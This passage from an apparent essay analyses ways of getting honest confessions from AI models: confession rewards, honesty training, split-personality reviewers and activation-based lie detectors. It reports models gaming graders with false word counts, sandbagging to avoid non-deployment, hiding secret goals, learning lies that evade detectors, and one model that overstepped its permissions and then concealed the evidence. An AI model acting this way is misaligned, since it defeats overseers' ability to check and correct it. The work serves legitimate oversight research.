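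Someone who knows the answer is 4 can probably guess that others will say 3, while those who say 3 are unlikely to foresee that anyone will say 4. Asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of others' answers can therefore show who is better informed, provided they respond honestly. If the system rewards people for being hard to predict, they can exploit it by predicting honestly and answering at random.

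*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) uses predictions in a way that still rewards honest answers. Everyone gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people collectively predicted, even if few people chose it. Suppose 30% of respondents say 4 and 70% say 3, but the average predictions were 10% and 90%. This part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so 4 earns ln(30/10) = 1.10 and 3 earns ln(70/90) = −0.25. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

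We can expect honest answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds an unusual opinion therefore expects it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Prelec shows that honest answers maximise the expected score even for respondents who believe they are in the minority. But the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted, whether or not they are true. If 30% of respondents shared an unusual mistake that the rest did not expect, the mistake would also score 1.10.

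The method has had some success with people's reports about their own misconduct. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John and colleagues that asked psychologists anonymously whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More admitted it under Prelec's scoring than in a control group, although nobody could check whether the additional admissions were true.

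## Rewarding language models for confessing

The psychologists who admitted to questionable research practices answered anonymously, so they lost nothing by doing so. Agents that cheat for gain usually have something to lose by confessing. The relay in the grid experiment would have lost its advantage if it had admitted to altering values, so the coordinator could learn nothing by asking it. Self-reports might be more informative if an agent could keep what it had gained and earn an extra reward for truthfully describing how it got it.

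OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method built on this idea, and the company's researchers give the full details in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. They applied the method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that score well. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to confess. In its confession, the model lists every instruction and goal its answer should have met, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer met each of them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, and the model isn't penalized for anything it admits.

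In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count the words reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter look correct to a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had described the sport as asked but had not kept to the word counts.

### Why a model that cheats might confess honestly

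Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that cheats on a task usually won't cheat again in its confession. The judge that scores confessions can also be fooled, but in their view telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with code that doesn't work, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. It then has to write a confession for a judge that also accepts false denials half the time. If the judge accepts honest admissions more often than that, the model gets more reward on average by admitting that it cheated.

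Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so, however hard the original task was, and more blatant cheating should be easier to prove. Second, a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for undisclosed faults.

The same argument fits the deterrence condition, (p − q)F ≥ g, where p is the chance that the judge rejects a false denial, q is the chance that it rejects an honest admission, and F is the reward for an accepted confession. The gain g is what the model gets by denying what it did. In OpenAI's method g is zero, because the model keeps the reward for its main answer whether it admits or denies what it did. Any positive F then satisfies the condition, as long as p is greater than q.

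The weak point is the assumption that lying takes more effort than confessing. A model could deny a fault simply by reporting that it met every requirement. Where faults are very hard to find, the judge might accept 95% of such reports, and an honest admission would earn more reward only if the judge accepted it more often than that. OpenAI's format makes a bare denial harder by requiring the model to justify its assessment of each requirement.

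### What 4.4% is a share of

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions, exploiting flaws in a grader or making up facts. Averaged over these tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the model concealed more than 4.4% of its misbehaviour. It confessed to about 91% of its offences if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but to only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. Deciding whether a guilty model will own up requires knowing how often it confesses when it has misbehaved, and OpenAI says only that it is "very likely" to.

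In one experiment, a model learned to confess to close to 100% of its failures. The researchers trained it on tasks like the chef's letter and deliberately used a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, for example by adding false word counts, so the judge caught fewer failures as training went on. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate. They also remained accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to confess every time.

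This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade the work can still reward honest reports about it. But this fault was very easy to confirm, because even a judge that counts poorly can check one sentence once the model has pointed to it. An admission that a legal argument rests on a misleading reading of a case would be harder to verify.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but it made the model more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying that it wasn't sure what had happened.

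In one test, training seemed to have the opposite effect. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, it gave full confessions less often. In most of these cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay under the limit, the motive that distinguishes sabotage from poor performance.

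Most of the missed confessions were honest errors, caused by ambiguous instructions or by the model not noticing its mistake. A confession can't reveal a fault that the model is unaware of, such as a false claim it has accepted from another agent.

### Did the models have any reason to lie?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that the tests measured honesty. They tempted the model to misbehave in its main answer but put little pressure on it to lie about this afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training. Marks argued that if it wasn't lying in its confessions to begin with, the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps more thorough reports.

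Barak agreed that the researchers had chosen the tests to induce bad behaviour, not dishonest confessions, and that the untrained model confessed quite well. Wu then checked the untrained model's missed confessions and found none where it had deliberately left something out. This supports Marks's reading, since training can't reduce deliberate omissions if the model wasn't making any.

Marks had also suspected that the model was only learning what the judge scoring its confessions rewarded. Wu replied that a different judge had scored the tests. The training judge scored how accurate a report was, while the test judge checked whether the model had admitted one particular offence, such as answering questions wrongly on purpose. Marks withdrew the suggestion. Wu conceded that the judge seemed to score longer confessions higher, and that a long report has more sentences that could be mistaken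 for an admission. On some tests, the model falsely confessed slightly more often after training.

Wu thought the word-count experiment answered Marks better, because the model there had learned to deceive the grader without anyone teaching it to. But the researchers did not also run the experiment with no reward for confessing, so nobody can tell how much the reward improved the confessions. Marks suspected that they might have improved anyway as the model became familiar with its own tricks, while Barak expected that they would have stayed the same.

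Marks's objection doesn't refute the theory. The theory predicts that a model will confess honestly if it gains nothing by denying an offence, and the model mostly did. But testing a model that was never inclined to lie can't show whether rewarding confessions would change one that is.

### Teaching models that lie to own up

Two studies tested models that did lie when questioned, but trained them on examples of honest answers instead of using rewards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers trained the model both to give the false answers and to admit they were false.

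They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal and strict instructions not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although this cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

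When the original GPT-4.1 had a secret goal, it denied it every time. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. With follow-up questions, the researchers recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

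Training changed only what the model said when questioned. The model was as likely as before to carry out the secret goal, and as likely to go unnoticed by another model monitoring its work.

How the model was trained matters to the dispute over confessions. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit false answers, and not also to produce them, most of the benefit disappeared. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the researchers recovered no details on any task. They suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less truthful about those answers, which gives the training in admission something to correct. A model trained only to give false answers judged its own answers correctly 72% of the time, down from 99%. Marks concludes that honesty training works only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied.

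A further experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. Training it to correctly call that answer false produced almost none of the benefit, while training it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. Training a model to be honest therefore requires knowing what it believes, because a list of correct answers can be misleading where the model is sincerely mistaken.

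These models lied because their instructions told them to, so confessing also meant disobeying. Training made the model somewhat less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt this was the main reason for the confessions, but say it probably contributed. They also warn that their results may not apply to goals a model acquires in training, which it might be unable to put into words.

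#### Models trained to lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that Marks also worked on, had five settings, three of which used models trained to be dishonest. One model had learned to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of any such instructions. Another had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score models' answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this when asked about its goals. A third solved maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other two settings used an ordinary version of Claude that gave false answers under pressure.

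The researchers trained these models on conversations unrelated to their particular lies. In one, a model told to play down safety faults in cars tells a driver that a grinding brake is normal, then admits that this was dishonest. Across the five settings, the average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also prompted the models to be honest. Training on other material, such as computer code, raised the rate much less, so the models had not merely forgotten how to lie.

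Results varied widely around the average. With the best method, honesty was close to or above 80% in three settings, but the model with the chocolate recipes remained the hardest to make honest. Training it for honesty worked in 36% of cases, compared with 10% for prompting alone.

Wang and colleagues also tried something close to OpenAI's separate confession. They trained models to use a marked "honest-only" mode, hoping it would share the model's knowledge but not its dishonest habits. This worked no better than training the model to be honest in ordinary conversation. The models still sometimes lied in the honest-only mode, even when the researchers gave it its own peculiar style. OpenAI's method relies on a similar separation, but it trains the confession with rewards and on a larger scale. Barak remained cautiously optimistic that it would work.

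Separating the reviewer from the model more completely has had better results. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer as a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model works. When the model has finished, the researchers switch these weights on, and the reviewer examines the answer with access to the computations behind it. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained, like Anthropic's model, to exploit invented flaws in scoring and never admit it.

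| Reviewer | Exploitative answers reported | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama saw the same answers but had never learned about the invented flaws. The gap between 46.1% and 96.6% is therefore good evidence that the reviewer drew on the model's own knowledge. The reviewer could even explain individual choices, for example that the model had mentioned a country's population because its scoring system favoured this.

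With p = 0.966 and q = 0.047, a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain would deter cheating. However, half the answers in the test were exploitative. If only one in a hundred were, about five out of six reports would be false alarms. Dietz and colleagues also give the best result from two to four wordings of the review request, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

### Confessing to things that never happened

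A system that rewards admissions should also account for false ones. *Did you lie?* tested whether ordinary models would admit to bad habits they had never learned, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such habits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, so an overseer that believed these admissions would have wrongly concluded that it had all four. Two Qwen models admitted to them on at most 2.5% of the questions.

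Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem in the model that needed a password. They had it continue the conversation by writing both the user's next message and its own. In these continuations, the model labelled 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. If every solution it labelled wrong were penalised, deterring false answers would take a penalty of at least 2.7 times the gain from a false answer, and that penalty would often fall on honest work. OpenAI's judge offers some protection because it rewards accuracy rather than admission itself.

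It is also hard to be sure that a model trained to lie knows that what it says is false. *Did you lie?* found that many such models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Wang and colleagues accept that the model with the password may sometimes have thought its wrong answers were right, in which case some of the improvement in "honesty" came from the model getting better at mathematics.

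### A lower charge for owning up

Courts and regulators have long dealt with people who have a reason to lie about what they did. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much an authority can charge offenders who come forward. Suppose the authority catches one offender in five (p = 0.2) and the penalty is F = 50. An offender who stays silent can expect to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the charge for confessing is just under 10, every offender who understands the odds will confess.

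This barely changes the incentive to offend. Breaking the rule is still worthwhile for anyone who gains more than 10 by it, just as it was before the authority offered the lower charge. But the authority saves the cost of looking for people who have already come forward.

Suppose 30 out of 100 firms gain enough to break the rule, and each inspection costs 3. Without confessions, the authority inspects 20 firms at a cost of 60 and catches six offenders, who pay 300 in total. With confessions, all 30 offenders pay just under 10 each, or almost 300 in total, and the authority inspects one-fifth of the other 70 firms at a cost of 42. But it must process 30 payments instead of six, so the scheme saves money only if each payment costs less than 0.75 to collect.

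Inspections are still necessary, even though the guilty firms have all confessed and there are none left to catch. Any firm that inspectors condemn is therefore innocent. If they condemn one in twenty of the honest firms they examine, each honest firm loses 0.2 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5 on average. This also weakens deterrence slightly, since breaking the rule now costs an offender only 9.5 more than obeying it.

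Offenders may also confess to something minor to hide something serious, as a model might admit to an impolite tone but not to tampering with a test. Kaplow and Shavell propose still checking people who make small confessions, though less often than those who confess to nothing. Suppose the charges are 10 for a serious offence and 4 for a minor one, and nobody can lose more than 50 in all. The authority should check 20% of those who confess to nothing, about 13% of those who confess to the minor offence and none of those who confess to the serious one. A serious offender who confesses only to the minor offence pays 4 at once and expects to lose about another 6 (0.13 × 46), which adds up to the same 10 they would pay for confessing to the serious offence.

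In practice, many offenders don't confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount is often too small, that some people underestimate the risk of being caught, and that others don't know they have done anything wrong, such as a firm unaware that a chemical is regulated. Some also know that their own risk is unusually low. An offender who faces a 5% chance of losing 50 expects to lose 2.5 and will not pay 10 to confess. A software agent would be in the same position if it could recognise the tasks on which nobody can run the grader again.

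### What happens when a confession has a cost

If p, the chance of being caught, is zero, offenders won't accept any penalty for confessing. The authority can then get confessions only by letting offenders keep everything they gained.

Under OpenAI's method, a model that cheats and confesses earns both the reward for cheating and the reward for honesty, so it has as much reason to cheat as before. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Developers can still use them to learn which graders their models are fooling and fix those graders, which reduces the gain from cheating next time.

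Suppose a developer goes further and subtracts a penalty from the model's reward whenever it admits to cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by denying that it cheated, so the penalty replaces g in the condition for honest confessions. With p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and a confession reward of 25, the model will still confess if the penalty is at most 0.4 × 25 = 10. Above that, denial earns more reward, and the developer loses both the penalty and the information. The developer can raise the limit by increasing the reward for honest confessions, but only if the judge can tell a false denial from an honest admission. Confessions can therefore reduce the work of checking, but they can't deter behavior that nobody is able to check.

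Where checks exist, the two can work together. The client in the earlier example paid 10 more for a job reported as finished, re-graded half of those jobs and imposed a penalty of 60 for each false claim. An agent that admits failure gives up the extra 10, while one that falsely claims success expects to lose 30 in penalties. As long as the client carries out the audits, an agent that fails has good reason to admit it and gains nothing from having failed.

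A developer can also penalise disclosures by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. Suppose a developer penalises shortcuts, and the penalty also falls on any reasoning that mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Either way, fewer shortcuts appear in the reasoning, so a developer who judged the model by its reasoning would think the penalty was working.

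A model writes its reasoning to solve the task, not to answer an accusation, so the reasoning isn't a confession. Barak and colleagues see the two as complementary. The reasoning may reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession covers only what the model was asked to confess. In their tests, a monitoring model trying to work out what had influenced an answer often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. But confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, so they might keep working if future models stop reasoning in readable words.

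Penalizing either kind of disclosure could teach a model to stop disclosing, but concealment does seem to hurt performance. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety report on Google's model of that name, the model can often keep its intentions out of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. On easy tasks, where a model has little need to reason in writing, concealment may hardly affect performance.

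## Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity

A lie detector is a classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to predict whether an output is a lie. The model does not produce these numbers for anyone to read, so they provide evidence that does not depend on what the model says about itself.

### How a detector learns to score an answer

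Most such detectors are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran conversations through the model and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the end of each answer. If x stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, the score is

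1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

which is always between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until answers labelled deceptive score close to 1 and answers labelled truthful score close to 0.

A score of 0.9 can mean a 90% chance that the answer is a lie only if the answers being tested resemble the training examples and contain lies in the same proportion. Otherwise, a high score means only that the activations look more like those of the labelled lies. A developer therefore picks a threshold and treats every answer that scores above it as suspect. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate p and the false alarm rate q. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies when q was 0.1%, and about 91% when q was 1%.

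A lie detector is trained on examples already labelled as lies or honest answers, so it learns whatever distinction the labeller drew between lies and errors. Cundy and Gleave labelled an answer deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. In one of their examples, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the false answer given to the finance chief is that nothing unusual has happened. A model that had misread the log might give the same answer by mistake, and the answer would still be labelled deceptive. The labels seem more reliable when the model has been instructed to lie, but the classifier may then learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie.

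### Training a model with a detector in the loop

Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A rater in a hurry may prefer a convincing lie that a careful reviewer would spot, but careful reviewers cost more. Cundy and Gleave tested a compromise that uses a lie detector to select which answers the careful reviewer sees.

Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer written by other language models. They trained the detector on 5% of these, using the correct labels. For the rest, they simulated the raters with fixed scores. A truthful answer scored 1. A lie scored 2 if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector flagged it, because a flag sent it to the careful reviewer. A false alarm also led to a review but did not lower the truthful answer's score.

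A missed lie therefore scored 1 more than the truth (g = 1), and a caught lie scored 3 less than a missed one (F = 3). Honest answers lost nothing, so under the deterrence condition honesty should score higher on average once p exceeds one third.

The researchers compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the raters' choices scores them. The model then becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average. In DPO, the model learns from existing pairs of answers instead of writing its own. The table shows three of the trained models.

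| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in training | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the detection rate fell, and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

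The model trained with the detector lied almost all the time, even though the detection rate of 57% is well above one third. The prediction fails because it assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. The 57% is an average over lies that other models had written. GRPO reinforced whichever answers scored best, and the lies it produced almost never set off the detector, so p for those lies was close to zero. Danish taxpayers do much the same when they leave out only the income that nobody else reports. Deterrence depends on p for the safest lie an agent can find, which a test on a fixed collection of lies will overestimate.

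DPO gave the model little chance to find such lies because training used only one pair of answers per question. The model mostly learned how often raters preferred lies in general, which explains the gradual rise.

The honest results under GRPO may not hold with a better reward model. When the detector caught more than 90% of lies, one that it missed still scored 2, but the reward model was trained on too few missed lies to learn to favour them. When Cundy and Gleave used a stronger reward model with access to the true scores, GRPO models generally lied more at the same detection rate. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which responses are rewarded. Detectors also become more accurate as models grow, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

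How often the model lied also depended on a penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while with a weak one the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time. The penalty works even when a lie goes undetected, because it applies to the change in behaviour. It also limits changes that developers want, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers are using ever weaker versions of it to train reasoning models.

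A developer who wants to save money on reviews will set the false-alarm rate, q, low. Raising q from 0.1% to 1% increases the number of needless reviews from 10 to 100 for every 10,000 truthful answers. But it also raises detection from about 68% to 91%, and GRPO models went from mostly lying to mostly honest across that range. False alarms do much less harm than missed lies here, so the developer should accept more of them than would be fair if each one punished an honest agent.

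The detector in this experiment read the activations of the original Llama as it processed an answer, not those of the model that had learned to lie. The results show that training can produce lies that a fixed detector misses, but not whether the lying model's own activations would have revealed them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic coding environment and found that models trained against a detector either stayed honest or became deceptive in ways that hid the deception.

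### Lies unlike the training examples

Cundy and Gleave cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, a penalty of about 1.06 times the gain from lying would be enough to deter it. However, a detector in use will meet lies unlike those in its training, and Cundy and Gleave describe detectors' ability to handle unfamiliar material as only moderate.

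A detector can also lose its accuracy after it is built. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) highlights a result from Taufeeque and colleagues in which a model received ordinary training on a coding task, with no detector penalty and so no reward for fooling a detector. The AUROC of deception detectors outside that domain still fell from 0.991 to 0.376. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detectors usually scored a lie lower than an honest answer. At some thresholds q was therefore higher than p, and at those thresholds no penalty could have deterred lying. A developer would need to retest the detector after every round of training.

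#### What would count as a confirmed lie

Testing a lie detector requires examples that are certainly lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers have almost no such examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most, in which a model misleads someone because of what that person will then believe. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex. A poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to fold, and would play differently against someone who never folds. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector's success in catching it is weak evidence that the detector would catch strategic deception.

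Role-play makes the labels even less certain. One scenario in the MASK benchmark has the model play a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents when the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK counts this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to a scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, in which a model plays a trading bot that conceals an insider tip from its boss.

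A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that its belief about itself had probably changed. If so, a detector would be right not to flag the claim as a lie, but researchers who assumed Gemini still knew its real identity would count this as a missed lie.

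Examples are easiest to label as deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But a detector could pass a test made of such cases just by recognising stated plans, and it would then miss deception when the model doesn't state its intent.

Detectors may work on strategic lies, but nobody can currently show that they do, and a company would want such evidence before it withdrew a profitable model because of a detector's score. The researchers see more promise in agents that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict a claim. For example, an airline can already use its own database to test whether a detector catches invented refunds. Testing is hardest where no record exists, which is also where a detector would be most useful.

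### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's December 2026 findings.

An agent may consider that it is being watched without behaving differently because of it. But if it thinks it is being watched, it has reason to believe that p, the probability that a lie is caught, is high. Its good conduct then shows how it behaves when it expects a lie to be caught, and an agent that is honest only under observation would behave the same way. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish that agent from one that is honest even when unobserved. The tests would need to include situations that the agent takes for ordinary work.

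A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The study covers few models and matches tests to real cases only approximately, but it rules out correcting for suspicion by simply marking every test result down.

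Developers can't rely on a model to mention when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model's activations can help explain why it did something, which a log of its actions can't easily show. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something off limits, then removed the evidence and described this as innocent tidying. Anthropic's researchers found that internal patterns they associate with concealment were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into words labelled the action a "cleanup to avoid detection". The translation is still an interpretation that someone has to check, and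 such cases were very rare.

Test awareness also affects the detectors. If the model suspects a test in most of the situations where researchers collect its lies, a classifier may learn what lying looks like when the model suspects a test, which may differ from what it looks like in deployment.

### Whether activations make belief observable

Singh objected to FIPA's sincerity rule because nobody can observe what an agent believes. Reading a model's activations partly answers this objection when its weights, the numbers fixed by training, are public. Two companies in a dispute could then run the same model on the same text, apply the same detector and agree on the score.

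The companies would still have to agree on what the score means. Whoever labelled the training examples had to infer the model's beliefs from its other answers, its instructions or its actions, so the detector still depends on those inferences when it scores new cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. On that view, a belief need not leave one recognisable pattern in the activations. A high score is indirect evidence of a lie, though it can be good evidence if someone has measured p and q in similar conditions.

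Singh was also concerned with open systems, where a company that sells access to its model has good reason to keep the weights from a rival. The company could run the detector itself and share the score, but the rival would then have to rely on the company's own report. An auditor trusted by both sides could run the detector on the company's premises. The auditor would also have to confirm that the inspected model is the one that sent the message, and return whenever the company retrained it.

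A company could instead run a rival's message through its own model, much as Cundy and Gleave's detector used Llama to judge answers from other companies' models. This requires no access to the sender, but the conversations their detector judged also contained the facts that the lies contradicted. The partner in the grid experiment received only the relay's values, so its activations would have contained no information about the true ones. A company that has the facts can compare the message with them directly.
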